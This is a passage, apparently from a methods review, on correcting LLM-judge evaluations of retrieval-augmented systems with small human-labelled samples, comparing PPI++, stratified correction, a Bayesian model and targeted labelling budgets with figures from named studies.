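The labelled sample has to include responses from each system, because otherwise the developer cannot tell whether s and t differ between them. PPI++ also needs the labelled responses to be a random sample of those being evaluated. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that missed the true lead of 4.8. With such a weak judge, PPI++ relies mainly on the labelled questions, which may have favoured Gemma by chance.

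The sample must cover each kind of context too. If all of B's labelled responses had ordinary errors, the developer would estimate t as 0.60 and never learn that the judge accepts true but unsupported claims. The developer can group responses by whether the context is sufficient, whether it conflicts with common knowledge and how long the response is, then correct each group separately and weight the results by how often each group occurs in use. Lee and colleagues suggest doing this for short and long responses. But 200 labels spread over eight groups leave only 25 in each, with perhaps two or three unfaithful responses among them.

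*The RAT* uses a Bayesian model to combine human labels with judge verdicts. It estimates how often retrieval succeeds, how often the system abstains after success or failure, and how often its answers are then correct. The model allows the judge's error rates to differ across these situations instead of assuming a single s and t. In the test with Apertus, adding 5,000 judge verdicts to 200 human-labelled cases narrowed the interval for proper behaviour only from 9.4 to 8.0 points and hardly changed the average error.

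Choosing what people label helped more. Starting from 100 fully labelled cases for Qwen, von Däniken and colleagues added 500 human labels of a single type. The interval for proper behaviour was 10.5 points wide when the new labels recorded whether retrieval had succeeded, and 13.2 when they recorded whether the answer was correct. For the share of correct answers, the interval was 7.5 points wide with answer labels and 15.0 with retrieval labels. A team that mainly wants to know whether its system abstains at the right times should therefore spend more of its labelling budget checking the retrieved documents.
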